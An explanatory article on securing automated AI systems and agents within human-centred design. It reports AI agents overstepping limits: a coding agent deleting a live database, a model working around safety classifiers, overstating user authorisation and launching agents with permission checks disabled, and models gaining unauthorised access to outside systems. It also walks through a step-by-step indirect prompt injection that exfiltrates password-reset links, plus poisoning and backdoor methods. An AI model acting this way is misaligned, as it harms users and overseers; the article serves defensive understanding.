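# Cybersecurity in the human-centred design of automated AI systems

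## What automated AI systems, cybersecurity and human-centred design are

Cybersecurity in the human-centred design of automated AI systems means protecting machines that act on their own from misuse, while keeping them useful to the people they serve and under those people's control. It combines the older subjects of automation, computer security and design for human use.

An automated AI system carries out actions, physical or digital, with little or no human input at each step. Examples include driverless cars, which steer without anyone approving each turn, and algorithms that trade shares faster than any trader could follow. An AI agent is an automated AI system built on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that uses software tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, to work on a task a user has given it. A chatbot's bad answer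 usually does harm only when someone acts on it, but an agent can do harm directly, as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out. The index catalogues 30 widely used agents from public documents. To qualify, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls without help and to change things on a computer, not just read them.

Lifts and washing machines are automated, but they follow fixed rules. In the handbook chapter *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) distinguishes such machines, whose output is predictable, from AI systems, whose output is probabilistic and varies with context. This complicates security because a designer cannot list in advance everything an AI system might do and check each possibility.

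### Levels of automation

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation which, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), originated in the remote operation of undersea equipment. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. The Society of Automotive Engineers applied the same idea to cars, with six levels from no automation to full autonomy.

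For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels and name each after the role that remains for the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Suppose an electricity bill reaches an assistant that can read email and make payments. The work might divide like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens to the bill |
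|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user asks for a summary of the bill, then pays it personally |
| 2 | Collaborator | The assistant fills in the payment form; the user edits it and can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans the month's payments and asks the user which bills matter most |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant prepares everything and needs only a yes before the money leaves |
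| 5 | Observer | The assistant pays; the user can read the log or shut the whole thing off |

Staufer and colleagues applied these levels to products as of the end of 2025. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Business agents often operated at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, nonetheless repeats the view that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation. The disagreement is mostly about how to define full autonomy. One scale in the compendium reserves the term for a system that performs all tasks without oversight, whereas Feng and colleagues' level 5 requires only that the user have no say in the task at hand.

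Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice. The same model with the same tools can run at any of the five levels, so a developer cannot justify an agent's independence by its capability alone. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the tools available. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency, while one with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. A designer can therefore make a system safer by limiting what it can do or by involving the user more often, and these are separate decisions.

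### Human-centred AI and Shneiderman's two axes

Human-centred design means designing a thing to fit the people who will use it. In Xu's history, operators had to adapt to machines until the Second World War, after which engineers began adapting machines to operators. A similar mismatch arose in computing in the 1980s, when personal computers spread but their makers still designed mainly for experts. Human-centred AI applies the same approach to AI systems, judging them by how well they serve and inform people and how well people can control them.

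In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that that last condition is compatible with automation, because automation and human control are separate quantities and good design can raise both. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, by contrast, each step up moves some control from the person to the machine, so more automation means less human control. Shneiderman had repeated this one-dimensional picture in his own writing before rejecting it.

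His everyday example is the phone camera, which automates a great deal while taking very little control from the photographer. It sets the aperture and focus automatically and compensates for a shaking hand. The user sees a live preview, frames the picture, decides when to shoot, and can touch the screen to move the focus if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it.

Plotting automation against human control gives four regions, which Shneiderman illustrates with devices that give hospital patients pain relief. A plain morphine drip has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that chooses doses from body sensors and the time of day is more automated, but the patient still has no control, and the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger gives the patient control with little automation, and it locks for six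 to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. The design he favours keeps the trigger but uses software to work out a suitable dose, and it explains the limits to the patient. It also connects hundreds of pumps to a control centre where hospital staff watch for failures.

Shneiderman does not want every device to combine high automation with high human control. An airbag has to fire before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano do not want the playing automated. He warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic flight-control system relied on a single sensor, the manual did not describe the system, and the pilots had no training in how to override it. Too much human control can also kill, so a jet's reverse thrusters will not engage until a gauge in the landing gear detects the ground. Later accounts sometimes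 oversimplify his view. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats the whole region of high automation and low human control as a problem, although Shneiderman deliberately placed airbags and pacemakers there and said that they need extremely careful design and testing.

Shneiderman reports no experiment, and he lists objective measures of control and autonomy among the things researchers still have to develop. The camera example shows that control and autonomy can coexist in at least one device. It is less clear that they can coexist in an agent handling open-ended tasks, and Shneiderman places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier.

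Whether more automation means less human control also depends on what "control" means. If it means deciding each action, automation reduces control almost by definition, because the person no longer decides the steps that the machine does. If it means setting the goal, seeing what the machine is doing and being able to override it, more automation does not necessarily mean less control. The second sense is the useful one for automated AI systems, since a person who had to decide every step would have no reason to own one, but the product has to make this kind of control possible. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, are both highly automated, but Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent asked for approval at sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Comet gave users no easy way to intervene between the request and the result.

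### The vocabulary of security

In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011), information security means protecting information and information systems to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, so a stranger should not be able to read the networked pain pump's log and learn that the patient is ill, and perhaps how ill. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy information, such as the pump's maximum dose. Availability means that the system works when people need it, so an attacker can do damage just by switching the pump off.

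An asset is anything that an attacker could damage or steal and that the design must protect. One definition collected by NIST, the US standards agency, covers anything that has value to an organisation, including people. The pump's assets include the log, the dose limit and, above all, the patient. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. A simple drip has hardly any such points, but the networked pump's sensors and line to the control centre, which make it more responsive to the patient, also give an attacker more places to start.

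Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. If staff at the control centre only need to watch for failures, their software should be able to read the pumps' status but not change a dose. An intruder who captures that software can then spy on patients but cannot overdose them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder on shared computers, includes the rule among eight design principles. Their example is an airline whose booking clerks can make and cancel reservations but cannot print the full passenger list.

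Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why security is so hard to demonstrate. Its aim, preventing *all* unauthorised use, is a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, someone would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat, since a test in which an attack fails is evidence only about that attack.

### From psychological acceptability to usable security

The last of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is psychological acceptability: the interface should be easy enough to use that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". They add that the mechanism should match the user's picture of what needs protecting, because users who have to translate that picture into a very different language of settings will make errors. On this view, a confusing security control is a security flaw even if its code is sound.

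This is the origin of usable security, the study of security measures that people can understand and will use correctly. Its best-known early experiment came 24 years later, when Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email. The program had an attractive graphical interface, and its makers advertised it as accessible to novices. Each PGP user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and a private key, which is the only key that can decrypt it.

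Twelve experienced email users each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. A third of them succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it for him. Of the eleven who worked out how to encrypt, seven used only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not open the messages.

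Twelve participants are too few to estimate a failure rate for the public, and none of them could explain public-key encryption beforehand, so the result applies to novices. In one respect, the test was easier than using PGP in ordinary life, because the instructions told participants to encrypt and ordinarily nobody does. Whitten and Tygar's definition of usable security software first requires that people be reliably aware of the security tasks they need to perform. They must also be able to work out how to do those tasks, avoid dangerous errors and be comfortable enough to keep using the software.

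Whitten and Tygar give several reasons why ordinary interface design is not enough for security. Security is a secondary goal, since people sit down to send email, not to manage encryption keys. Security rules are abstract, and good feedback is hard to provide because only the user knows which settings they want. A single weak point can compromise the whole system. Once a secret has been exposed, nobody can be sure that an attacker has not already read it. All of these problems apply to automated AI systems, and the user may also not be at the screen when a mistake happens.

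### An assistant for email, calendar and payments

A hypothetical AI agent reads a person's email, keeps their calendar, sends messages and makes payments. Some products already work in similar ways. Staufer and colleagues list six business platforms whose agents can run with no human involvement once an event such as a new email triggers them, and four agents that ask the user only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

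In its crudest version, the assistant has the same access as the user to all four services, starts work whenever a message arrives, and acts without asking anyone first.

| Service | What the assistant can do | Who can send it text this way |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read every message and attachment, old or new, including bills, medical letters and password-reset links | Anyone who has the address: friends, employers, shops, mailing lists, strangers |
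| Calendar | Read, add, move and delete appointments | Anyone who can send an invitation or edit a shared calendar |
| Messages | Write to anyone in the user's name | Anyone who replies |
| Payments | Send money from the user's bank account | Anyone who issues an invoice or writes the reference on a transfer |

The user also types requests, and the developer supplies standing instructions. Only these two have the authority to direct the assistant. But everyone in the right-hand column can add text to its input, and a language model processes a stranger's email as text, just as it does the user's request. An ordinary mail program also accepts messages from strangers, but it only displays them.

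## How automated AI systems are attacked

An attacker can reach the email assistant without a password because it reads whatever strangers send. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers on agent security, sorts attackers by their level of access. An external adversary can only change something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. A user-level adversary can type into the agent or insert words into what the user types. An internal adversary can reach a component such as the model or its memory. Kim and colleagues consider the external adversary the most constrained but highly realistic, and the internal one the most dangerous but less practical.

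Their list has six routes of attack. Other catalogues are longer, and *Agents of Chaos* (November 2026) describes 284 separate attacks, but these rely on far fewer principles. One of those principles predates AI agents and concerns computer vision.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an input altered so that a model misreads it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the best-known recipe, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015):

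$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, for example the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set during training. $J$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would increase or reduce the error. The sign function keeps only that direction, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. So the brightness of every pixel changes by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the error.

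A simple model shows why such small changes matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 0.5. If the total for a stop sign was 0.3, it is now −0.2, and the model fails to detect the sign. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.016 (0.0005 times the square root of 1,000).

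The effect grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has far more than 1,000. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over small steps for the same calculation to apply. In their best-known example, changing each pixel by 0.007, which a human would not notice, changed a network's classification of an image from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%. The attacker needs the gradient, and therefore access to the model, but inputs that fool one model often fool another, so a substitute model built by the attacker may be good enough.

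### Attacks on cars, drones and robots

Pixel changes too small to see rarely work outside a computer, because a change in camera position or lighting alters every pixel by more. Physical attacks use visible patterns instead. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed a pattern of a few black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti but would fool a classifier from many distances and angles. When they put the stickers on a stop sign, the classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. They had trained the classifier themselves and knew its weights.

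Wang, Xie and colleagues, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), tested published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial vehicles and found that overall success was much lower than academic papers had led people to expect. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function in a particular car, but they did not generalise. One likely reason for the low success is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. An attack that hides a sign must then work in nearly every frame, because the system needs to recognise the sign only once. A high error rate for a classifier is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on the whole car.

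Some newer robots pass camera images to a model that also reads text, which gives attackers an easier method. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues steered such models by placing signs with printed commands in view of simulated drones and cars and a small real robotic vehicle. This attack needs no gradient, and anyone nearby could read the signs. It is more like the attacks on the email assistant than the altered panda image.

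### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data. Unlike an adversarial input, it changes the model itself, usually to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017) with a traffic-sign detector. They added training pictures of stop signs bearing a small sticker and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained detector misread more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. It read ordinary signs about as well as a detector trained on clean data, so testing it only on ordinary pictures would not have revealed the backdoor.

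In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a language model barely grows with the amount of training text. They trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the largest more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, which for the largest model was 0.00016% of the training text.

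Kim and colleagues classify model poisoning as an attack by an internal adversary. The 250-document result suggests that an outsider might manage it too, by publishing pages and hoping that a developer's web crawler collects them. However, the backdoor in that experiment only made the model produce gibberish. This does not show whether so few documents could teach an agent to send money to a stranger, or whether that behaviour would persist through the later stages of training. The developer of the email assistant probably rents its model from another company and cannot inspect the training data, so it mostly inherits this risk.

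### Prompt injection, step by step

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an AI system reads, and the system wrongly treats that text as an instruction. The injection is direct if the attacker puts the text in the user's request, and indirect if the text is in a document, web page or email that the system retrieves. An indirect injection doesn't require the attacker to interact with the system directly.

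The weakness comes from how language models take in text. In an ordinary program, the instructions are the code, and a stranger's email is data that the code handles. Michael and Roesner (2026) write in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that agents unavoidably mix up instructions and data.

In the crude version of the email assistant, which has all the user's access and asks nobody before acting, an attack could go like this:

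1. A stranger sends what looks like a question about an old invoice. One passage is worded as an instruction to collect the user's recent password-reset messages and forward them. The sender can hide the passage from human readers, for instance by making the letters the same colour as the background.
2. The email's arrival starts the assistant. Its software assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, some notes about the user, and the full text of the email.
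3. The model processes all of this together. Developers train models to give a stranger's words less authority than the user's, and usually the training works. This time it fails, and the model treats the passage as part of its job.
4. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox. The software runs the search, because the assistant has permission to search the mailbox.
5. The results go back into the model's input, and the model outputs a second request, to send a message containing them. The assistant has permission for that as well.
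6. The attacker opens one of the reset links and takes over an account. The user may later find an odd message in the sent folder, unless the assistant has deleted it.

Each action in this attack is one that the assistant performs every day for good reasons, so software that checks only whether an action is permitted would allow them all. The attacker never guesses a password or exploits a bug in the mail server. This version of the attack breaches confidentiality. A passage that caused a payment would breach integrity, and one that sent the assistant into an endless loop, running up charges for its owner, would attack availability. Kim and colleagues include this kind of resource drain among their seven risks.

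Something close to steps 1 to 5 has happened with a real product. Kim and colleagues describe EchoLeak, in which a malicious document embedded in a business email entered an agent's retrieval system and caused the agent to send sensitive data to the attacker's server, without any action by the user. They also describe a way for data to leak that a designer could easily overlook. Some agents' software automatically fetches any web address in the agent's answer, for example to display a picture. If an attacker can influence the address, private data can leak as part of it, even if the assistant has lost its permission to send email.

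Attackers can also mislead an assistant with false data rather than instructions. Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the plumber, and a stranger has sent a convincing invoice in the plumber's name with a different account number. The assistant follows the user's request but pays the wrong person. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection and treat it as a separate route of attack. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss the invoice because it contains none. Fraudsters have long sent people false invoices, and the same remedy applies, which is to check the account number against something the sender cannot control.

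### Tampered tools and stored memory

A model chooses among its tools by reading their names and descriptions, which are part of its input. An attacker can therefore publish a tool whose description contains an instruction to the model. An attacker can also publish a tool with an accurate description whose code does something extra. If a user adds a parcel tracker written by a stranger, its description is in the model's input every time the assistant runs, even when no parcel is due, so the stranger doesn't have to rely on the assistant reading a malicious email. The description could contain an instruction unrelated to parcels, such as to copy an outside address into every message the model sends. The user saw a name and an icon when installing the tracker and has probably never read the description.

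An attack can persist through an agent's memory. Many agents store notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and one false note can influence the agent's behaviour long after the user has deleted the email it came from. The software usually searches these notes by meaning. It converts each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that notes on similar subjects get similar numbers, and it gives the model the notes closest to the current task. A false note helps the attacker only if the software retrieves it at the right moment. Kim and colleagues describe attacks that adjust the wording of a false passage until its embedding is close to those of the questions the attacker expects. In the email assistant, a false note might give a new bank account for the landlord and have no effect until the rent is due.

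Kim and colleagues define memory poisoning as direct manipulation of the memory store, so they list it under the internal adversary. An outsider might get the same result through prompt injection if the assistant writes its own notes after reading email. The evidence for this route is weaker, because researchers who study memory poisoning nearly always choose by hand where the poison enters. Their experiments show more about what a poisoned memory does than about how easily an outsider could poison one.

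### Stolen credentials and other ordinary attacks

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system is still an IT system, so the older attacks still apply. An attacker can flood it with traffic until it stops responding, intercept its communications, or talk an employee into giving access. Ditz and colleagues add bribery, coercion and disgruntled staff, which they think computer security tends to neglect. The paper also mentions a newer kind of attack on the person overseeing the system, in which the attacker manipulates the AI's explanation for a decision so that the overseer sees a false reason.

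The email assistant is an attractive target for conventional thieves because it must hold credentials for the mailbox, calendar, messaging account and bank to work while its owner is asleep. An attacker can steal these from the developer's server without using prompt injection or interacting with the model at all. Kim and colleagues cite real cases in which servers connected to agents exposed users' conversations and credentials. They also list familiar web attacks, such as entering database commands into a form, among the ways to reach resources through an agent.

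### The Instagram accounts and Meta's support assistant

Meta's support assistant shows how an ordinary flaw can combine with an AI system. Meta announced the assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026, according to *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026). Its functions included helping people who had lost access to their accounts, and a user could ask it to email a password-reset link.

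Attackers asked it to send the links for other people's accounts to their own addresses, and it did. The only preparation Tangermann describes is using a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be in the account owner's region. Some attackers posted videos showing how to do it. SecurityWeek reported that the accounts taken included those of the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and a senior figure in the US Space Force.

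The abuse began before the story broke in June. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, cites a listing by Maine's attorney general that puts the start at around 17 April. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, gives 31 May as the date of discovery, so the company did not notice the abuse for about six weeks. Hackers' messages reviewed by the news site 404 Media suggested that the flaw had existed for several months.

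Meta told Maine that 20,225 people were affected. The company describes its counts as upper limits because they include every account where someone reset the password through the tool, the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), and an intruder had probably logged in. Some of those logins may have been by the real owners. Tangermann wrote on 1 June that attackers could get through two-factor authentication by changing the email address, but Meta said in its letter that they could log in only where it was off. Meta's version is probably more reliable because it is later and the company gave it in a formal notice to a regulator, although it is the company's account of its own failure.

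News reports described hackers tricking a chatbot, but Meta says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in a separate code path meant the system did not check whether the address matched the one on the account. If Meta is right, the attack exploited a missing authorisation check and was not prompt injection. The attackers were the users and made their request openly, so they did not have to confuse the model about whose instructions counted. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles already include complete mediation, the rule that a system must check every access for authority.

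The AI was still relevant, because Meta had given a conversational system that anyone could talk to the ability to start a password reset. However the model interpreted a stranger's request for access to a famous account, the system sent a reset link. Meta switched the tool off and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it found the problem, then required identity checks for the affected accounts. It planned to add the missing check to the recovery code before relaunching the tool.

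### What automation adds

Most of these attacks resemble older attacks on people, such as emails from strangers asking for money or passwords. Some recipients comply. Automation weakens three limits on such attacks: a person reads at human speed, usually has access to one person's affairs, and may hesitate or ask a colleague.

The most obvious change is speed. The assistant could get from step 2 to step 5 in well under a minute, at any hour, and then repeat the process for the next message. This speed also allows attacks on a larger scale. If Meta's figure of 20,225 accounts is right and the abuse lasted from 17 April to 31 May, attackers took over an average of about 460 accounts a day. A human support desk could have made the same mistake, but it is hard to imagine one making it that often for six weeks without anyone pointing it out.

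Wide access lets a small deception cause a large loss. A stranger who fooled a mail program could at worst misuse the mail, but one who fools the assistant through an email can also reach the bank account. Kim and colleagues describe agents along seven dimensions of flexibility and argue that more flexibility generally means less security. How far the agent relies on untrusted sources, what it remembers and which tools it can use determine how many ways an attacker can get in. Whether the developer or the model decides the sequence of steps affects how easily the attacker can then redirect the agent. The sensitivity of the data, the power of the actions and the richness of the user interface determine how much damage an attack can do. The crude assistant is near the risky end of nearly all seven dimensions, as is almost any assistant people would pay for.

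An agent can also act before anyone has read its output. EchoLeak, for example, needed no click from the user. Some business agents in Staufer and colleagues' index start work when an email arrives, so there is no natural point for a person to check what they are doing unless the designer creates one.

### Harm without an attacker

Automated AI systems can cause harm even when no one attacks them. One way is overreach, when a system goes beyond the task it was given. In 2025, for instance, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database.

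Developers have begun to report how often their models bypass security controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for them reports that monitoring of the company's own use of Mythos 5.1 caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched further agents with their permission checks disabled. These events made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and they were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own. Even at that rate, a widely used agent can cause many such incidents, and monitoring may miss some of them.

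The consequences can affect outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests, though nobody had set out to harm them. Anthropic had looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These were tests of hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to how often an email assistant would do anything similar.

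The distinction matters to designers because the two problems need partly different remedies. A better filter for hostile emails won't stop an assistant from cancelling a week of appointments because it misunderstood "clear my diary". Limiting what the assistant can do helps in both cases. Researchers often handle the two problems together. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, ten assume an agent that is not malicious but is fallible, whether because of prompt injection or because it makes things up, and six define no threat model.

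Some harm involves both an accidental error and a deliberate attack. Coding agents sometimes try to install nonexistent software packages because the model has generated a plausible name. Attackers have learned which names models tend to generate, and they register malicious packages under those names, as Kim and colleagues describe.

### How often attacks succeed

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It has been falling, at least among Anthropic's models. The agency Digital Applied (2026), summarising the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that adaptive prompt injection attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, against 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts per scenario. Adaptive attackers change the attack in response to what fails, which makes the test much harder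 than one using a fixed list of known tricks. At 0.41%, an attacker still succeeds about four times in a thousand attempts, and sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing.

Later models have continued the trend but have not ended the problem. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Three weeks later, it published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which performed as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so the results reflect the robustness of the model more than that of the products customers use. Anthropic also warns in the card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

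Published attack success rates vary widely even when a product's safeguards are switched on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an Auto Mode in which an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's permission. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 prompt injection scenarios against Auto Mode ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for Auto Mode that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. He set up a website so that the agent would run his code while taking sensible steps to complete an innocent request, even though nothing in the attack told the model to do anything harmful.

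Both results can be right, because Auto Mode resisted the 72 attacks tested in the 720 runs, and Rehberger's attack was not one of them. His sample is too small to estimate a success rate, but an attacker needs only one attack that works reliably. His attack also resembles the false invoice more than the hidden command, so a defence that looks for instructions where they don't belong would have little to detect.

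Evidence from outside the companies' own tests is patchy. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) reviews 66 studies of agent security from 2022 to 2026, but bases its map of demonstrated attacks on only 22 experimental studies that came with artefacts, such as code or data, for others to examine.

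## What the guidelines for human-centred AI say about security

Someone designing the email assistant can start from several published sets of guidelines for human-centred AI. These mostly deal with systems that confuse people, treat them unfairly or take decisions out of their hands, rather than with attackers. A set can make security a separate requirement, leave it implicit in a general demand for safety or trustworthiness, or omit it. If security is only implicit, a team that has to make its assistant "safe" may think it has finished once the assistant rarely makes mistakes, even if a stranger can still direct it by email.

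### Fifteen recommendations for teams, companies and industries

Shneiderman's two axes describe what a good design looks like. His recommendations on governance concern the people who have to produce one. Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, lists fifteen of them at three levels:

- **Software teams:** audit trails and tools for analysing them, software engineering workflows, verification and validation testing, bias testing, and explainable user interfaces.
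- **Managers of an organisation:** leadership commitment to safety, hiring and training oriented to safety, extensive reporting of failures and near misses, internal review boards, and alignment with industry practice.
- **The industry and its overseers:** government regulation, external audits by accounting firms, insurance against AI failures, civil society organisations, and professional bodies and research institutes.

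None of the fifteen headings mentions security, attackers or misuse. However, in the paper that introduced the two axes, Shneiderman lists increased cybersecurity among "still broader goals", together with privacy, social justice and protecting the environment. He also warns that malicious actors can manipulate recommender systems to change election results or spread hateful messages, and suggests that giving users more control could limit this. A Research Features article about his work predicts that human-centred AI will help to reduce adversarial attacks, but doesn't explain how. It isn't obvious how more user control would stop an email from redirecting the assistant while its owner is asleep.

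Shneiderman treats security as part of a general aim, which he calls reliable, safe and trustworthy AI. Several of his recommendations are still useful against attackers if the designer adapts them. The clearest case is the audit trail, which he compares to the flight data recorder in civil aviation. He points out that after a stock market "flash crash", market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs of the trades. A log of what the assistant had read just before it forwarded the password-reset links would likewise lead an investigator to the stranger's email. Air accident investigators can usually assume that nobody has tampered with the recorder, but an attacker who controls the assistant can try to make it delete the evidence. The designer therefore has to add a rule that the assistant can add entries to the log but never change or delete them.

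Testing needs a similar addition, because usability tests with typical users can miss security flaws. According to Research Features, verification and validation aim to make it likely that a system does what users expect and unlikely that it does unexpected harm, and they include usability tests with typical users. Meta's support assistant could have passed such a test. A typical user who has lost access to an account asks for a reset link at their own address and gets one. The missing check shows up only when a tester asks for a reset link for somebody else's account, which typical users don't do.

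Reporting near misses also works less well against attacks than against accidents. A pilot who nearly has an accident wants to prevent the next one, but the first person to notice a security flaw may be an attacker, who has no reason to tell the company. Designers who follow this recommendation should therefore also give outsiders a way to report security flaws.

Nobody has yet shown that the fifteen recommendations work as a set. According to Research Features, each still needs research and testing to validate it, no industry is likely to adopt them all, and Shneiderman expects wide adoption to take decades. A complete system, according to the article, depends on many outside products and services, some of which can change daily. A test of the whole system may therefore be out of date soon after it is finished, which matters a good deal for agents.

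### Eighteen guidelines for the interface

Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, wrote for a narrower audience, the people who design what users see. All of them were working at Microsoft, Weld as a visiting researcher. They sorted their 18 guidelines by when each applies during a person's use of a product:

| Stage of use | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Initially | Make clear what the system can do; make clear how well it can do it |
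| During interaction | Time services based on context; show contextually relevant information; match social norms; mitigate social biases |
| When wrong | Make the system easy to invoke, to dismiss and to correct (three guidelines); scope services when in doubt; make clear why the system did what it did |
| Over time | Remember recent interactions; learn from user behaviour; update and adapt cautiously; encourage granular feedback; convey the consequences of user actions; provide global controls; notify users about changes |

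The team developed the guidelines in four phases. It began with 168 candidate guidelines from academic papers, industry sources and public articles, grouped them into 35 concepts, and removed those that were too vague ("build trust"), too specific or not particular to AI, which left 20. In the second phase, eleven team members spent an hour looking for cases where 13 products followed or broke the guidelines. The team then merged some guidelines, split others and dropped a few, leaving 18.

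In the third phase, 49 practitioners of interface design and research each examined one AI feature in a product they already knew. The study covered 20 popular products in ten categories, such as navigation, music recommendation, voice assistants and email. For every guideline, participants looked for examples of the product following or breaking it. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the team had 785 responses. The product followed the guideline in 313 of them, broke it in 277 and fell in between in 89. In the other 106, the participant judged that the guideline did not apply. The team then reworded nine guidelines that had caused confusion. In the last phase, eleven experts compared the old and new wordings and preferred the new one in all but one case.

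This is a more thorough test than most guidelines of this kind receive, and it supports the conclusion that designers can mostly understand the guidelines and can recognise them in many kinds of product. Amershi and colleagues did not measure whether products that follow the guidelines serve people better, and they did not ask any participant to play an attacker. They recruited participants through mailing lists at a single large software company, though some were interns from universities elsewhere.

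None of the 18 guidelines covers security. The closest the paper comes is a remark that search engines may have good reason not to explain their rankings, since explanations would help people who make web pages to game them. Security is probably missing largely because Amershi and colleagues chose guidelines that someone could check by inspecting an interface. They dropped a few that they considered important but that evaluators could not find on screen, such as being especially conservative when a system is new. Inspecting an interface would also not reveal a missing authorisation check or a tool with more access than it needs. The omission therefore does not imply that Amershi and colleagues thought users don't care about security.

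Suppose the email assistant follows all 18 guidelines when the stranger's message about the old invoice arrives. The guideline on scoping services applies when the system is uncertain about the user's goals, but a model that treats the hidden passage as part of its task may show no sign of uncertainty, so it may not stop to ask. The guideline on easy correction doesn't help either, because the user cannot take back a reset link that the attacker has already opened. An explanation of why the assistant forwarded the messages would be useful, but only after they had been sent.

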